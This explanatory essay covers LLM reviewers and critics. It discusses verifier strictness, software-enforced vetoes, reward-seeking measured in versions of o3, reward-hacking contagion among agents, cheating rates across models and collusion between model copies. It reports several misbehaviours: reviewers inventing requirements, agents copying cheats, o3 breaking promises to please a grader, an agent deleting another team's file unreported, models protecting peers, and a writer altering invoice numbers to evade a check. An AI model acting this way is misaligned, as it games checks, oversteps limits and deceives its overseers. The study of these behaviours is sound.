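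Real models show a similar trade-off. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be more critical of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model then correctly located the error in 18.0% of flawed solutions, up from 12.8%, but accepted only 78.6% of sound ones, down from 94.0%. On an easier set of problems, however, a similar prompt mostly improved both figures, perhaps because the model was better able to check whether a suspected error was real.

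A prompt can lower a model's threshold for rejecting code without asking it to be strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models judge short programs. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs they accepted had little room to improve, and fell from 1.0% to 0.8%. Some of the programs labeled correct had real bugs. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rise in false rejections was smaller, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

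*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), an earlier study that Farrag repeated, sorted the models' mistaken objections into types. Some models invented requirements and rejected programs for breaking them. Others treated slow programs as incorrect or predicted crashes without evidence. A critic told to find fault can nearly always find something to say. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a person checked 100 AI reviews of flawed claims. Every review contained criticism, but 56 missed the actual flaw.

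Adversarial instructions can also fail completely when reviewers share a mistaken belief. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test disproved it, which is another reason to suspect that much of the error detection at Isotopes comes from executing code.

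### A veto in a prompt and a veto in software

If a veto exists only in the main agent's prompt, the agent can still deliver work that the critic has rejected. To enforce the veto, the software has to withhold the work until the critic approves.

For this, Isotopes relies on a program that moves work from one stage to the next by fixed rules. A rejection therefore sends the work back to the writer, even if the writer disagrees with the criticism. The paper describes the user's approval of the plan as "architecturally enforced" too. This is an advantage over Rubber Duck, which can only advise.

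However, the critic sees the result only after the executor has run the code. This order is harmless when a program only reads invoices. If a program could also pay them, the critic might reject its work after the payment had gone through. To let the critic veto payments, the software must therefore require a separate permission to pay and grant it only after the critic approves.

Software can also enforce the steps of a check. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code access to an online archive of papers so that it could compare citations with their sources, but it never retrieved a paper in the astrophysics reviews. Their system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code with detailed instructions found 26.7%. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage (53.3% against Claude Code's 60.0%), probably because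 the models had already learned more of that literature. Skepthical also used models from three companies, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference in astrophysics.

Unlimited retries can weaken even an enforced veto. Suppose a critic overlooks a particular fault 20% of the time, independently on each reading, and the writer keeps resubmitting the work without fixing it. The chance that the critic has accepted the work is 20% after the first attempt and 59% after the fourth (1 − 0.8⁴). At Isotopes, 109 sessions needed at least six extra attempts, although these may have been spread over several steps.

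The critic may also become more lenient over repeated attempts. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check mathematical solutions, sometimes after an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The earlier exchange reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points but did not detectably improve the models' ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The models had mainly raised their threshold for objecting. If repairs to the same piece of work have a similar effect, a developer could avoid it by starting a fresh session for each review and limiting the number of retries.

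Enforcement also makes the critic's false alarms more harmful, because the writer has to change work that was already sound. Farrag tested what happened when reviewers wrongly rejected a program and proposed their own fix. After he excluded programs that later proved to have real bugs, 35 of the 121 fixes (29%) failed the tests or did not run.

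## Whether one model in two roles has one aim

At Isotopes, the writers and critics run on models from different companies, so they differ in more than their prompts. If a developer uses one model for both roles, only the prompts can make the roles' aims differ. Whether that is enough depends on what an aim is for a language model and where it comes from.

### What could count as an incentive

An auditor in Gujarat who reported high emissions could lose a customer, and under the new system an auditor who reported false readings could lose part of the fee. A model has no fee or career to lose. A developer can write in the prompt that the reviewer will earn $100 for every fault it finds, but nobody will pay it, and an ordinary model couldn't keep the money from one call to the next. The promise may still change the review, as any other instruction might.

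Training is a closer parallel to pay. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be automatic tests or another model. Scoring has normally ended by the time the model reviews payment orders, so a reward can't influence it the way a share of the money influences a dishonest approver. But training can leave the model with a lasting tendency to work out what a grader would reward and do it.

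*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers satisfy a model's unintended preferences when this costs little, but not if they notice the model acting dangerously. A reviewer would then have something to lose by being caught, provided that it has such preferences and acts on them.

We can test for an aim without settling whether a model really wants anything, by changing the circumstances and observing what its behaviour tracks. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, the agent's behaviour fitted both the aim of getting the coin and the aim of reaching the right-hand end. Similarly, a reviewer that approves a bad order may have misread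 it, or may be pursuing something that approval serves. Changing what approval leads to is one way to find out.

### If a model has no aims

Some developers may think that incentives don't apply to a model, because it computes likely text and gains nothing from it. On this view, a reviewer can only be right or wrong, and the important measure for a pair of models is how often both are wrong together. This view is practical because anyone can count joint failures without a theory of models' incentives. It also fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a model's ratings of a patch hardly changed when it was told, in a new conversation, that it had written the patch.

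The view is harder to defend if verdicts depend on what the model expects a grader to reward. A reviewer that wrongly assumes unmarked invoices are in pounds will probably do the same next month, so today's count of joint failures remains a fair guide. But a reviewer might report faults only because the developer's test resembles the settings in which graders reward it for doing so. The count would then look reassuring during the test but might be a poor guide afterwards.

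### If the prompt sets the aim

Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model might take on whatever aim its prompt assigns. A barrister may likewise prosecute one week and defend the next, with the same education and blind spots both times, and courts rely on the two sides to oppose each other. If models work like this, the same model can serve as both a writer that tries to get an order approved and a critic that tries to stop it. Detailed prompts made some critics find many more planted errors, but that could be because the prompts gave better directions, not because they changed the critics' aim.

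A barrister's fee, reputation and professional rules also discourage changing sides. A model in a role has only its context, which includes text that the developer didn't write. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such text affects cheating, which here means getting past an automatic check without doing the task properly. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated.

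The agents may have inferred from the label that whoever set the task did not mind cheating. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

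Vaid's results are good evidence that context can greatly change a model's conduct while its weights stay the same. They are less encouraging for a developer who wants to control that conduct with a role prompt, because the change came from a teammate's work, and a reviewer has to read the writer's work. Vaid's main comparisons involve agents doing tasks, so they don't show that a reviewer who reads a cheat becomes more willing to approve it. But they are a reason to test a strict reviewer on work that contains cheats before relying on it.

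Agents that work for long periods without human oversight may also gradually move away from assigned goals that were clear at the start, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. A reviewer that starts a new session for every order has less opportunity to drift than one that works through a thousand orders in one conversation.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wanted

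If a model's aims come partly from training, it carries them in its weights into every role. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI looked for one such aim, reward-seeking, in versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way, and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number. A late version of o3 answered 4 when a stray block of data in the context showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

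Most cases are harder to read, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to set the grader against somebody else. They couldn't rely on a statement in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Instead they changed what the model had learned, in four steps:

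1. They described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one harmless programming habit and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader rewards building a list with a compact Python expression called a list comprehension, while users prefer a loop.
2. A language model expanded each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what the parties preferred but did not show AI models acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
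3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader and the other party had swapped preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

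If the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

The method needs the second party because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that others share it. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began writing comprehensions to please them.

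### The shift towards the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three programming habits and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training therefore did more than make the model more responsive to any authority it had read about.

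A test of honesty shows the size of the shift more clearly. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
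|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty brought the rate down to 9%. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which put it under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

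These results are hard to explain if models have no aims and only make errors. Both copies had the same task and instructions, so a misreading of the promise should have affected them about equally. They differed in what they had learned about who wanted what. The instructions in the prompt also can't explain why the late version responded so much more strongly than the early one.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the released o3 may have behaved differently after safety training. The researchers also had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean that that model seeks reward very little or that the documents did not work as intended.

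Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. A test on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests was more convincing, because Højmark's team had no part in making them. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, cheating raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly.

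### Why training might produce reward-seekers

A grader scores what a model does, and any other trait that tends to accompany high scores can spread as well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait and w is the factor by which selection multiplies whatever carries it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the tests check. These answers score 0.9 on average and the others score 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. If a round of training multiplies each kind of answer in proportion to its score, the share that involves guessing rises from 20% to about 27% (0.20 × 0.9 / 0.66), even though guessing was not a grading criterion. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates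 from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in real language models during training.

More varied training tasks may also favor reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly every task, while a trick that works on one kind of task helps only when that kind comes up. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. If real training works the same way, the general-purpose models that can fill every role in a pipeline may also be the most likely to bring a trained aim into each one. This is still a hypothesis. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which could help researchers test it.

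Choosing a relative of the writer's model as the reviewer may not remove such a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked an owl-related trait through ten generations of models in three lineages. After the first step, the models were trained on numbers instead of text about owls. The trait appeared in 100 of 180 outputs at generation one and 38 of 180 at generation ten, compared with none of 300 from the original base model. A measurement of the models' internal activity detected it on every prompt, even at generation ten. The owl trait is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that an aim such as reward-seeking would persist in the same way.

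### What this means for a reviewer

Højmark and colleagues did not ask any model to review another's work, so applying their results to reviewers requires a further argument. If one model fills both roles, both calls use the weights that produce any tendency to please graders. The tendency may be stronger in one role, because reward-seeking can depend on the task. For example, a model might reason about graders when it writes programs but not in an ordinary chat.

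The two calls can have an equally strong tendency without sharing an aim, just as two chess players both want to win but are opponents. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says a classic reward-seeker "wants high reward on the current episode". An episode is one attempt that a grader scores, and the writer and the reviewer may have separate episodes.

The reviewer's behavior therefore depends largely on how training scored reviews. If graders rewarded finding real faults, a reward-seeking reviewer would expose the writer's faults even though both calls used the same weights. If graders rewarded objections that merely sounded convincing, the reviewer would still oppose the writer but might also reject sound work.

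The dangerous case is training that scored a whole team of calls by whether the final program passed its tests. Both calls would then share the aim of getting the program through, and training would have given neither an incentive to report a fault that the tests could not detect. The reviewer's incentives would therefore not be independent, and a prompt telling it to be hostile would work against its training. Developers who buy access to a model usually can't tell which kind of training it received.

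A direct test would apply the o3 method to reviewing. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward approvals and another that graders reward confirmed faults, then give both the same 200 payment orders, half of them faulty. They would also have to ask each copy about the faults in a neutral setting to check that it could recognise them. They could then repeat the reviews with prompts that mention a conflict of interest, such as a payment or loyalty to the supplier, and with prompts that assign a hostile role.

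Suppose the copy that expects a reward for approvals passes 50 of the 100 faulty orders with a neutral prompt. If it still passes 45 with the hostile prompt, the role has hardly affected its aim. If it passes only 5, the prompt has overcome most of what the copy learned. The researchers would also need to count the sound orders it rejected.

### How much conduct differs between models

Using a different model for the reviewer might separate the aims more reliably than a prompt, if models differ enough in how they behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store.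 The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates that Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported in their coverage of its launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
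| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is so wide that the choice of model clearly matters. Which company made a model is a poor guide, though, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

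How often a model cheats is only indirect evidence of its aim. One model may cheat less than another because it can solve more tasks honestly, because its training discouraged cheating, or because it more often recognises that it is in a test. The automatic monitor used by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, may also miss some cheating, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

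The rates also come from agents doing tasks rather than reviewing other agents' work. A model that rarely cheats is a better choice to review a frequent cheater's work than another copy of the cheater, because it probably has less in common with the cheater. But it might still fail to report a cheat that it would not have committed.

### Collusion between copies

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, has argued that people can have highly capable AI systems check one another without the systems colluding. He made the case in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. According to Drexler, collusion is hard to arrange and sustain among systems with different knowledge, histories and objectives. Two calls to one model have much less of this protection:

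| Source of difference | Two separately trained models | One model in two roles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training and context | Context only |
| History | Training and earlier conversation | Earlier conversation only |
| Objectives | Training and role prompt | Role prompt only |

A developer can easily vary the context, for example by withholding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer, but both calls keep whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

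Shared weights might also make collusion easier to coordinate. A clerk who wants a forged invoice approved has to recruit the approver, who may refuse or report the attempt. Copies of a model might not need to communicate, because each could arrive at the same plan independently.

For the same reason, adding more copies of the reviewer gives less protection than adding independent reviewers. Suppose a scheme fails if any of ten reviewers refuses, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. All ten go along with it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 90% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. Real copies would fall in between, because differences in their contexts and randomness in their word choice can lead them to different decisions.

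Two instances of a model do not have a motive to collude just because they share weights. Copies in fresh sessions can't remember past favours or build up trust. A reviewer trained to expose faults would have a reason to report the writer, even if both were copies of the same model. Using separate models does not rule out collusion, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models from several developers protected other models without being instructed to.

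### Whether a bad aim is just another shared error

Someone who accepts all this could still object that a bad aim is only another kind of shared error. The supplier receives the wrong amount whether the reviewer misread the order or aimed to let it pass, and a count of joint failures includes both cases. On this view, a developer could ignore incentives and look only for a reviewer that fails on different items from the writer.

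A hypothetical example with two reviewers shows why the distinction is still useful. A writer has produced 40 faulty payment orders. In 20 it mistook Canadian dollars for pounds, and in the other 20 it paid an invoice the company had already paid. The writer's training rewarded it for orders that went through.

One reviewer comes from another developer and makes different mistakes from the writer, so it notices all 40 faults. But its training also rewarded orders that went through, and it reports none of the faults. The other reviewer is a copy of the writer that its developer trained further, with a reward for every confirmed fault. It reports the 20 repeated payments but still reads the amounts on the Canadian invoices as pounds.

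| Reviewer | Faults reported at first | After an instruction to check the currency | After a change to rewarding confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different mistakes, same reward as the writer | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Same mistakes, different reward | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 (already has this reward) |

Each remedy works on only one of the two reviewers. The example assumes that the reviewers respond only to reward and that a reward conveys no information. In real training the two remedies would overlap, because a grader with information about Canadian invoices would pass it to the reviewer through its scores. An instruction might change a reviewer's aim as well as its information.

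The real cases show the same difference. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported compliance less often after the rules on their selection and pay changed. The late version of o3 broke its promise far less often when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. By contrast, the coding agents that confused two kinds of circle had nothing to gain from the mistake. They needed a better grasp of geometry or a clearer specification.

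Unlike an error, an aim can also lead a model to work around a new check. Suppose the developer adds software that rejects any order whose invoice number has appeared before. This blocks repeated payments that the writer has overlooked. But a writer that is trying to get orders through may change a digit in the number, causing a kind of failure that earlier counts of joint failures did not cover.

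The objection is right that we can seldom tell the cause of a bad approval from that approval alone. A reader could easily have mistaken models' leniency towards their own patches for self-interest.
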